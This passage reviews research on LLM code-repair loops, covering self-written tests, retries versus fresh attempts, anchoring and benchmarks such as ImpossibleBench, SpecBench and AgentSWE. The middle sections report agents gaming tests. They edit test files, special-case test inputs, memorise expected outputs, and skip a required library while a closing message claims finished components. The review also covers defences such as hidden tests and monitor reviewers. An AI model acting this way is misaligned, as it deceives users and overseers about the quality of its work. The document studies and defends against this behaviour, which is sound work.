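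These errors do the most damage when the model is good at the task. GPT-4o got about nine in ten HumanEval programs right on the first attempt, so there were few wrong programs for the tests to catch and many correct ones for a wrong test to reject. Chen and colleagues found that on both HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed the model's own tests was more likely to be correct than wrong, so the loop was mostly repairing correct programs.

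On 450 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, more of the rejected programs were actually wrong, and GPT-4o improved from 46.0 to 48.0 percent. The other three models still scored lower, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from 55.8 to 49.3 percent.

Repair did less damage when the failure report omitted the details. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told only that its program was incorrect, it scored 55.8 percent on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, the same as before repair. On HumanEval+, it scored 86.6 percent with only the verdict and 79.3 percent with the details. A detailed report helps when the expected value is right, but when the value is wrong, the model may break a correct program to match it.

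Chen and colleagues also tried removing the expected values and the verdict. The model received only the test input and a trace of the variables as the program ran, and had to judge whether anything was wrong. After two rounds, all four models scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench than at the start, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Gains that small on 450 problems could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that the wrong expected values caused the harm, not the extra round of editing.

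### CoSPlay: improving the programs and the tests together

If self-written tests are unreliable, a system can try to improve them too, but it can check them only against the model's own programs. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the programs and tests against each other.

CoSPlay first has the model list several ways to solve the problem, and then how each one might go wrong. For `second_largest`, "sort and take the next-to-last element" would suggest a test with repeated values. Half of the test inputs come from these ideas and half are ordinary valid inputs. The model works out the expected output four times for each input, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

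It then runs 16 programs on 16 tests and records every pass and failure in a grid. Up to five rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. Replace any program that fails every test.
2. Rewrite the test that the fewest programs pass, not counting tests that none pass. A test with one or two supporters may share a mistake with them.
3. Take the test that most, but not all, programs pass, and repair the programs that fail it.
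4. Replace tests that all the programs pass or that none do, since they can't separate good programs from bad ones.

If several programs tie at the end, CoSPlay runs them on new inputs and picks one from the largest group that gives the same outputs. Correct programs should all agree, while incorrect ones tend to make different errors.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 1,345 programming problems, most of them from contests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the share of tests with a correct expected output rose from 14.6 to 78.3 percent, and the share of problems solved rose from 22.1 to 33.2 percent. The baseline picks the best of 16 programs by their score on the model's ordinary self-written tests, and it uses less compute than CoSPlay. CoSPlay usually beat other methods with similar token budgets, though on one of the four benchmarks a 14-billion-parameter model did better by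 simply sampling 256 programs.

Test accuracy rose more than fivefold, while the number of problems solved rose by half. On Codeforces, the hardest of the benchmarks, 85 percent of the final tests were correct, but CoSPlay solved only 16.8 percent of the problems. A correct test can still be easy to pass. Requiring three of four answers to agree favours inputs whose answers are easy to work out, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can discard useful difficult inputs. The tests did become more useful for choosing among programs, however. When they were used to select from the original model's programs, the share of problems solved rose from 22.1 to 31.9 percent.

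Stronger models gained less. On samples of 200 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 65.7 to 68.2 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 53.8 to 55.3 percent. Hu and colleagues expect the method to work best when the model is neither too weak nor too strong for the problems. If it is too weak, wrong tests and wrong programs appear to confirm each other. If it is very strong, there is little left to correct, and the changes are mostly noise.

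Agreement also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If the model consistently overlooks the word "distinct", the programs and the tests will share the error, and the grid will still show strong agreement.

### Programs that fit only the visible tests

A loop can produce code that fits only the visible tests without any intent to deceive. Each revision responds to a visible failure, and the loop stops when those failures are gone, so it never corrects behaviour that no visible test covers. This matters little for a two-line function, but a large program can pass the tests in many ways without implementing the behaviour they were meant to sample.

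In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and the hidden tests use all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

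Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried. More search steps did not reliably close the gap. Keeping the candidate with the best visible score, as the loop in the previous section does, produced the largest gap for Codex but not for OpenCode, so that rule is not always harmful. But it can keep a program tailored to the visible tests over a sounder one that scores slightly lower on them.

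Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. The label fits one "compiler" that consisted of a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, and an agent that tried and failed would show the same gap. The gap is better read as a measure of how far visible scores overstate the program's quality, whatever the reason.

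*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) found an even wider gap. Coding agents were asked to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or repairing bugs. In the tasks that started from scratch, the builder had a written requirement and two sample cases, and could repeatedly submit its work for scores and feedback on those two cases. The finished agent was then tested on six held-out cases. Five models acted as builders, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

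Eleven of the 50 runs finished development scoring at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of these agents had the two sample cases written into its code. The held-out cases deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the samples leave out, so scores should drop somewhat, but not by 80 points.

In another set of tasks, the builder had to improve a working agent. These tasks give a cleaner comparison because the visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Part of the difference arises because picking the highest of several noisy scores usually inflates the result, as in AFlow's search. Wang and colleagues also found code aimed at the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

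The failures weren't all of this kind. Of the held-out executions that Wang and colleagues traced in the tasks that started from scratch, 58 percent failed a basic validity check, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. A clear report didn't always lead to a repair. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to existing agents, the final version in eight of ten runs still violated a requirement that the feedback had identified as violated.

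More visible cases helped only up to a point. On PDF translation, the average held-out score was 0 with no visible cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. On document-to-slides conversion, the corresponding scores were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Each figure averages only three runs, so the drop from 33.5 to 15.2 may be chance.

### Full marks without the requested library

Hidden tests can catch code that fits only the visible tests, but they too check only behaviour that somebody thought to test. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studies cases where the tests are sound and the agent still delivers the wrong thing.

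The task was to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in Angular, a framework for web interfaces. A working version in React, another framework, served as the specification. The 222 tests ran in a browser against a small demo application, because a table's behaviour can't be observed until an application displays it. The instructions explicitly required reusable parts rather than a monolithic demo.

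Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. Some runs had no access to the tests. In the others, the agent could run the tests at any time and see the names of those that failed, but could not read the test code. These count as visible tests in this report because the agent could use the results. Half of the runs with access also included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

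Afterwards, Ma and colleagues checked four parts of the table in each run: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They recorded whether the demo used the library for each part or contained its own copy of the logic.

| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts that bypass the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 12 |
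| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 10 of 12 |

Agents without the tests built real but incomplete libraries. When agents had the tests, eleven of twelve runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those eleven the demo did some of the work that the library should have done. One run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent's closing message described a finished set of components. The twelfth run, which scored 161, produced a real library, but the agent never ran the tests it had.

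In twelve cases the library contained the relevant code but the demo ignored it. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the code with an empty stub and rerunning the tests, which gave the same scores. When they did the same in a run where the demo relied on the library, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

This is one task with three runs per condition, so it can't establish how common the problem is. It does show that an agent can score almost perfectly without delivering the product. Even when Claude kept a working library, it wrote no test files of its own if it had access to the tests, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without access.

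### Tests that contradict the task

A correct library would have passed all of Ma and colleagues' tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that no solution can pass if it follows the task description. It alters the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that they contradict the description. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, like the faulty `[5, 5, 2]` test above. In the other, two tests have different expected results for the same input.

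The models had instructions to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to change the tests. They could read and edit the test files, and had up to ten submissions with feedback. Any pass therefore means the model broke the instructions, and Zhong and colleagues call the share of passes the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On the short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks and o3 passed 49 percent. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, or changed how the program compares values.

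The rate for tests with a single wrong value probably overstates deliberate evasion, because descriptions of real software issues are often incomplete and a model may sincerely take the altered test as a clarification. That explanation doesn't apply when two tests contradict each other. All these rates also come from an artificial setup and from 2025 models, so we can't infer from them how often current agents do this in ordinary work.

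The experiment is directly relevant to repair loops because Zhong and colleagues varied the number of submissions. Allowing several, with feedback after each failure, raised the average success rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. Retries give a model more chances to find either a real solution or a way around the test.

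### Hidden tests, protected files and outside review

Hiding the tests was the most effective defence in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, reducing the cheating rate to nearly zero. But the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to work out what to build. A designer can avoid most of that loss by showing some tests and holding others back. The held-back tests must then stay out of the loop. A test whose failure triggers another attempt has become a visible test, and the Angular experiment shows that an agent can work towards passing tests even when it sees only a list of their names and results.

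Making the test files read-only restored the models' success on the original tasks. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly been editing the tests. It does not stop a model from writing code that detects a test and treats it as a special case.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models cheat, as does giving them an honest alternative. In one variant, a model could report a flawed task to a person and end the run. The table shows the cheating rates on contradictory tests before and after each change.

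| Change | Model | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to report and stop | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report and stop | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The stricter prompt almost eliminated the behaviour on short problems but barely reduced it on larger ones. On the larger problems, the option to stop worked much better for the two OpenAI models, though much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. The option also gives a repair loop a good way to respond to accidental mistakes in the tests, which a loop that can only pass or try again lacks.

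A separate reviewer can look for errors the tests miss. If the tests accept one wrong program in ten, and an independent reviewer accepts one in ten of those, $f$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. For the model that is right 5 percent of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 34 to 84 percent. These figures hold only if the reviewer doesn't share the author's misreadings of the task.

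Model reviewers have so far been less reliable than that on large tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read transcripts of runs that had passed impossible tests. The two models flagged 86 to 89 percent of the LiveCodeBench cases. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 flagged 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 flagged 57 to 65 percent. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the model that wrote the code had kept the behaviour it was supposed to remove and justified this as backward compatibility. The reviewers also flagged some runs on unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues read a number of these and found that most involved edited tests or special treatment of the tests.

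A mechanical check can be more dependable than judging someone's reasoning when the question is narrow enough. Ma and colleagues found the unused libraries by disabling the code and rerunning the tests. The same method works for any request that names a particular part to build, because tests that still pass with that part switched off don't test it.

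## Repairing the failed attempt or starting afresh

A second attempt can succeed even if the model uses nothing from the first, so a repair loop may beat a single attempt only because it allows more tries. Testing whether the failed program and the failure report help requires comparing the loop with the same number of fresh attempts, each made from the original task alone.

If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

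$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each fresh attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, at least one of four attempts will succeed 76 percent of the time. A loop that writes one program, makes up to three repairs, and succeeds 70 percent of the time would do much better than a single attempt but worse than four fresh ones.

The formula holds for a single task, and using a benchmark's average score as $p$ gives too high a result. If $p$ is 0.6 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the average is still 0.3, but four attempts solve only 49 percent of the tasks. Researchers therefore have to run the fresh attempts instead of calculating their success rate from the average.

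Researchers comparing repair with fresh attempts also have to decide what to hold equal. If both methods produce the same number of programs, repair still uses more compute, because its prompts are longer and the model often writes an explanation before the new program. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues mention that simple comparisons also overstate the benefit of repair because some second attempts succeed only by correcting the format of the first reply.

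### Self-repair at an equal budget in 2023

Olausson, Inala and colleagues made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on Python problems from HumanEval and a sample of 300 from APPS. The model first wrote several programs. If none passed, it received each failed program with its error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. With $n$ initial programs and $r$ repairs of each, the loop could produce $n + nr$ programs, so the baseline was the same number of fresh attempts.

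The result depended on how the loop divided its samples between initial programs and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. In general, writing more initial programs improved the pass rate relative to fresh attempts alone, while repairing the same program more times rarely helped enough to justify the extra samples. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

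Repair helped little even in the best settings. GPT-4 beat its baseline on APPS by up to 8 percent, and GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. The gains were bigger on the hardest problems, up to 34 percent for GPT-3.5 on competition-level tasks. It was hard to predict where repair would beat fresh attempts, because both succeed more often on easier tasks.

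Olausson and colleagues suspected that the weak point was the model's explanation of the fault. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, the weaker model's repairs did better than both its fresh attempts and the repairs based on its own explanations. The researchers also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3 percent of the time with its own explanations and 52.6 percent with the human ones. On inspection, 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by the participants. Some participants said when they were unsure, but GPT-4's explanations never expressed uncertainty.

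These models are more than three years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the results with better explanations are still good evidence that a failed program can be worth keeping if something reliably identifies what is wrong with it.

### Choosing which program to repair

A loop can choose between repairing and starting afresh more than once. After a few attempts it has several failed programs, and it can choose which one to work on each time. *Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for making this choice, called REx (REfine, Explore, Exploit).

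REx treats the decision as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each program is a machine, and each repair attempt is a pull. The loop can exploit the program that passes the most tests or explore one that it has tried to repair less often. Every repair produces a new program, so the number of machines grows.

The method for choosing is Thompson sampling. For each program, REx keeps a probability distribution over how likely a repair is to succeed. It draws a random number from each distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. A program that passes many tests starts with a favourable distribution, and each failed repair makes it less favourable. A rule of this kind can be written as

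$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(1 + Ch,\; 1 + C(1-h) + N\big)$$

where $h$ is the share of tests the program passes, $N$ is the number of failed repairs so far, and $C$ sets how much the test results count at the start. With $C = 10$, a program that passes 80 percent of its tests begins with an average draw of 0.75. After six failed repairs the average is 0.5, the same as for an untried program that passes half its tests. If the original task is also on the list as an option, the rule can decide when to make a fresh attempt too.

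Tang and colleagues report that REx solved more problems with fewer model calls than earlier strategies, which always repaired the best program or worked through every program in turn. They tested it on programming contests, visual puzzles and a program verification task. According to *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), REx and its successors rely on scores and search statistics. The paper's system, CodeTriage, also uses the content of each proposed edit to choose which to pursue.

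REx assumes that at least some failed programs are worth repairing. Its test scores can indicate which program is closest to correct, but they don't measure how well the model uses a program in its prompt.

### Four kinds of retry

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, July 2026) separated the effects of the different parts of a repair prompt. The study used versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+ once at temperature zero, then retried the tasks it had failed up to eight times at temperature 0.8.

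There were four kinds of retry. A fresh attempt used the original prompt. The placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. The third also included the failing input, the expected value and the observed value. The fourth added an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
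|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.566 | 0.598 | 0.709 |
| Fresh attempts | 0.749 | 0.778 | 0.820 |
| Placebo | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.802 |
| Repair with test output | 0.688 | 0.735 | 0.810 |
| Repair with test output and diagnosis | 0.688 | 0.743 | 0.828 |

With the 1.5B model, repair with test output scores 12.2 points higher than no retry and 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. The scores imply that the first attempt failed on 164 tasks, of which fresh attempts solved 69 and repair solved 46. A study that compared repair only with no retry would have credited the test output with a gain that came from trying again.

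The test output had no statistically significant effect at any of the three sizes, changing the score by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points compared with the placebo. Showing the model the failed program did lower the score at the two smaller sizes, where the placebo scored significantly below fresh attempts, by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B. At 7B the gap was only 1.9 points, and repair with a diagnosis scored 0.8 points higher than fresh attempts, a difference well within chance.

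Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size, partly because a loop that succeeds sooner stops sooner. At 1.5B they used 63,000, compared with 129,000 for repair with test output and 345,000 for repair with a diagnosis. At the larger sizes they used only about a tenth fewer than repair with test output. These counts exclude input tokens, which would add to the totals for repair.

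Verma used the same tests for the failure reports and the final score. Any resulting leak would have helped the repair conditions that received test output, so it can't explain why they did worse. Using the same tests also means that the scores don't account for false passes, which would be a concern in a loop with fewer visible tests.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. A model that sees its failed program tends to edit it, even if the whole approach is wrong, whereas a fresh attempt can take a different approach. Verma scored the similarity of the text of consecutive attempts from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model saw its own program. Between 33 and 68 percent of those retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt (similarity above 0.95), compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh attempts.

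A near-identical program can still be a useful repair. The repair of `second_largest` added only `set` and a pair of brackets, so the old and new programs score about 0.955 on a common similarity measure. They would count as nearly identical, although the old program failed and the new one passed both visible tests. The measure therefore can't separate small, useful corrections from pointless copies. The evidence for harm comes from combining the similarity scores with the lower success rates.

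The results with a diagnosis fit Verma's account. Writing a diagnosis reduced similarity at all three sizes, and this condition scored best among those that showed the failed program, except for an exact tie at 1.5B. But the diagnosis didn't eliminate anchoring, while fresh attempts avoided it and used a fraction of the tokens.

Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt to test whether a longer prompt distracts a small model. The examples made no significant difference to the score, so extra code in the prompt doesn't seem harmful in itself.

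Verma then repeated the main experiment with the 1.5B model at full numerical precision, because the original runs had used compressed models. Verma also repeated it with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, a separate model family. The table compares the placebo with fresh attempts. Its last column divides the loss by the share of tasks that the first attempt failed.

| Model | First attempt | Loss from seeing the failed program | Loss as a share of first failures |
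|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 7% |

The loss appears in both families, and compression doesn't explain it. Verma found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's first score and its loss, and concludes that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer to lose. The loss as a share of first failures is roughly level for the four smaller models and drops only for the two largest. Verma's explanation may still be right, but six models from two families are too few to predict the loss for much stronger models.

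### Tasks that eight samples failed to solve

A month earlier, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, had run a similar experiment on harder cases. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. İşcan used 290 task-model pairs from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in which eight earlier samples had all failed the visible tests. The model then made four more attempts under each of five conditions. A pair counted as solved if one of those attempts passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones.

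| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Failed program and executed facts | 26 |
| Executed facts alone | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

The executed facts were up to six visible tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and expected outputs. The generic advice was a placebo, with the same program, layout and number of bullet points but no facts about the failure. In the three conditions that showed the program, the model was also told that the program had failed and was asked for a corrected, different solution.

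Showing only the failed program also worked badly here. Fresh attempts solved 25 pairs that this approach missed, and missed 7 that it solved. To check whether the instruction to correct the program was responsible, İşcan added it to the fresh prompt without any code. That version solved 23 pairs, so most of the harm seems to come from showing the code or from the longer prompt.

Adding the facts made up the loss, bringing repair level with fresh attempts but no higher. The model solved 22 pairs with the facts but not with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo but not with the facts, a statistically significant difference. Repair and fresh attempts solved largely different pairs, with 20 solved only by repair, 20 only by fresh attempts and 6 by both. They may suit different tasks, but two sets of fresh attempts would also differ by luck when successes are this rare.

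Giving the model the facts without its failed program did worse than fresh attempts, 15 versus 26. Anchoring can't explain this, because the model never saw the failed code. İşcan hadn't planned to test this difference, but it suggests that even accurate information can fail to help a very small model.

The hidden tests favour repair in one respect. Of the pairs in which some attempt passed the visible tests, 74 percent (26 of 35) were truly solved when the model had the program and the facts, compared with 62 percent (26 of 42) for fresh attempts. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that showing these models the expected values led them to write code only for the visible tests.

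### Whether the content of the report helps

In both studies, showing a small model its failed program with only a notice of failure worked worse than starting afresh. Neither study found a significant advantage for repair over fresh attempts. Repair loops also assume that the failure report is useful, and the results differ on this. In Verma's experiment, the test output gave no measurable improvement over the placebo. In İşcan's, the executed facts raised the number of solved pairs from 11 to 26.

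The choice of tasks may account for this. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time has only a 6 percent chance of failing it eight times in a row, but a model that solves it 2 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance. İşcan's sample therefore consists almost entirely of tasks on which fresh attempts rarely work. Verma's includes every task that the first attempt failed, and eight fresh attempts with the 1.5B model solved 42 percent of those. Many of those first attempts failed by chance, so another attempt can succeed without a report. If a report helped only with the harder tasks, its effect could be too small to show up in Verma's average.

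The repair prompts also differed. İşcan's could contain six failed tests, and each repair started from the best program so far, initially chosen from eight samples. The additional information and better starting program should both help repair. İşcan's models were also much smaller on average, and in Verma's data, smaller models' performance generally fell more when they were shown their failed programs.

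But İşcan's finding is not very stable. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, selected by the same rule of eight failures, the placebo did slightly better than the facts. Three pairs were solved only with the placebo, and one only with the facts. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but selecting hard tasks clearly doesn't guarantee that the facts will help.

İşcan also looked back at how close the failed programs had been to working. Repair with facts solved ten more pairs than fresh attempts when the best earlier program had passed at least a third of its visible tests, but eight fewer when it had passed none. This fits the idea behind REx that some programs are more worth repairing than others. İşcan then ran new attempts on 69 of the more promising pairs. Repair with facts solved six more than fresh attempts, which could be chance, and only one more than the placebo. Any benefit seems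 to have come from having a nearly correct program to work on, since the facts added almost nothing.

Running Verma's four conditions on tasks grouped by how often fresh attempts succeed would test whether task selection explains the conflicting results. If it does, the test output should beat the placebo only in the groups where success is rare. The existing experiments give fairly good evidence against bare repair in small models and mixed evidence about what a failure report adds.

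### FlowSteer's proof and the anchored model

A proof in an appendix to *FlowSteer* seems to contradict all this. Zhang and colleagues argue that each round of feedback never lowers expected accuracy, so working over several turns is at least as good as answering in one. Their argument is about the designer building a workflow, but it would apply equally to a model repairing a program.

Let $Z$ be the unknown correct answer and $H_t$ everything seen up to turn $t$. The probability that candidate $z$ is correct, given that history, is $\pi_t(z)$. The remaining risk is the probability that the best candidate is wrong:

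$$V_t = 1 - \max_z \pi_t(z)$$

The proof has four main steps:

1. New feedback may raise or lower a candidate's probability, but averaged over all the feedback that could arrive, the new probability equals the old one.
2. The average of the highest probability after feedback is at least as large as the highest probability before it. This is Jensen's inequality, which applies because a maximum is a convex function.
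3. The expected risk therefore can't rise, so $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid H_t] \le V_t$.
4. A reasoner that always gives the most probable answer is wrong with probability $V_t$, so its expected error can't rise either.

For example, suppose that the word "distinct" is missing from the `second_largest` task, and there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants repeated values ignored. The other reading has a 40 percent chance. With probability 0.6, feedback arrives that raises the first reading to 0.8. Otherwise, the feedback lowers it to 0.3 and raises the second to 0.7. The first reading still averages $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, as step 1 requires. But a reasoner that switches to the better reading each time is now right with probability

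$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.76$$

Anchoring breaks step 4. If the reasoner ignores useful feedback and always keeps its first reading, it is still right with probability 0.6. A model that copies a program after a test has proved it wrong does worse, because it chooses a candidate whose probability should now be zero. An ideal reasoner could ignore the failed program, so seeing it would never make the reasoner do worse. The 1.5B model did do worse, dropping from 0.749 to 0.688.

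Zhang and colleagues also state that informative feedback makes the improvement strict, but this doesn't always follow. If feedback moves the probability that the first reading is correct from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.55, it is informative, but the first reading remains the best choice in both cases, so expected accuracy stays at 0.6.

The last part of the proof compares policies, meaning rules for choosing the next action. A multi-turn policy can stop after its first turn, so the best multi-turn policy is at least as good as the best single-turn one. However, a trained model may not follow the best policy. The proposition is also stated for equal budgets, but the proof compares a single turn with several. Finally, the multi-turn policies include ones that ignore every failure and start afresh, so the result gives no reason to prefer repair.

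*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) similarly idealises a repair loop as Thompson sampling, in which the language model picks a program and its tests with a probability equal to their chance of being the best, given the task and all earlier results. The paper argues that models learn to approximate this from training data such as software histories, where failed attempts precede a fix. The evidence is indirect, namely that the programs remain varied while gradually stabilising over the rounds. The many near-copies in Verma's experiment suggest that this description fits small models poorly.

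### More precise failure reports

If models make poor use of ordinary test output, a more specific report might help. "Expected 2, got 5" shows that `second_largest` is wrong, but not which part to change. *FLARE* (Yao and Tong, 2026) adds a small diagnostic model that estimates how suspicious each line of a program is, and the repairing model uses this estimate as a guide. Because the diagnosis can be wrong, FLARE can also try repairs at several of the most suspicious lines and use the test results to choose which program to continue with.

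Yao and Tong tested FLARE with five models on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. When FLARE used only the most suspicious line, it beat NL-Debugging, the strongest rival method, in nine of ten settings, by 1.06 to 9.71 points. Searching over ten candidates added 8.97 points on average. When NL-Debugging was given the same number of candidates, FLARE's average lead was 3.39 points.

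The 3.39-point lead is the fairest of these figures for judging the diagnosis, because it doesn't include the benefit of extra candidates. It is reasonable evidence that more precise guidance can improve repair. But NL-Debugging also repairs programs, so the lead over it doesn't show that FLARE beats an equal number of fresh attempts.

Precise locations were less useful to coding agents in *From Finding to Fixing* (October 2026). The study gave repair agents lists of suspicious locations from six fault-localization methods and compared the results with repairs of the same bugs without a list. It tested three repair models, including DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 16 of the 18 combinations of method and model, the list made no significant difference to the number of bugs fixed. In the other two, it made the results worse.

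About one of the 18 uncorrected comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance, so the two losses are weak evidence of harm. The lack of consistent gains is more informative. An agent with search tools can often find the relevant code itself, and a wrong location may mislead it. The lists' gains on some bugs were offset by losses on others, so better localization might still help.

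### Newer and larger models

There is little equal-budget evidence comparing repair with fresh attempts on the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. Verma's largest model has 7 billion parameters, and İşcan's have at most 1.5 billion. *From Finding to Fixing* uses recent models, but it compares two kinds of repair. Akli and colleagues' tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 also did not include fresh attempts. Verma cites frontier-scale work in which forbidding agents to run code worsened their results only slightly, but that work doesn't compare repair with fresh attempts either.

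Repair will probably work better with stronger models. They should explain their own mistakes more accurately, which was the weak point that Olausson and colleagues identified in 2023. Their failed programs are also more likely to be nearly correct, so staying close to one should be less of a disadvantage. The narrowing gap in Verma's results is consistent with this, although repair only tied with starting afresh at 7B.

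The choice also depends on the type of mistake. If a model misses the word "distinct" in one attempt out of three, a fresh attempt is an effective remedy and takes little compute. If it misreads the task every time, $p$ is zero and no number of fresh attempts will help, but a report that gives the expected value for `[5, 5, 2]` may reveal the misunderstanding. A strong model rarely fails an easy task by accident, so its remaining failures may more often be consistent misreadings. That would favour repair, but only an experiment that tests both repair and fresh attempts can establish whether it does.

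Starting afresh also repeats more work as tasks grow. A two-line function is quick to rewrite, but an agent that discards an hour's work on a patch has to find the relevant files and reproduce the bug again, so the same budget may allow several repairs but only one new start. A loop can avoid some of this repetition by keeping the files it found and its test for the bug, and discarding only the failed code, which is the most obvious anchor on the next attempt.

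## How many attempts are worth making

The repair loops described so far allow anything from one revision to hundreds of steps, and their designers rarely explain why they chose that limit. Allowing many attempts makes sense only if the later ones keep improving results. On short programming tasks, most of the benefit comes from the first two to four repairs, but reasoning models can keep solving hard problems over more attempts.

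### Ten repairs in six configurations

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from each additional repair. It tests six configurations (five tools, one of them in two versions) for up to ten repairs with each of three fairly cheap models (Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini). The table shows five of the six configurations. Each number is the percentage increase in the completion rate relative to its level before that repair, averaged over the models.

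| Configuration | Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
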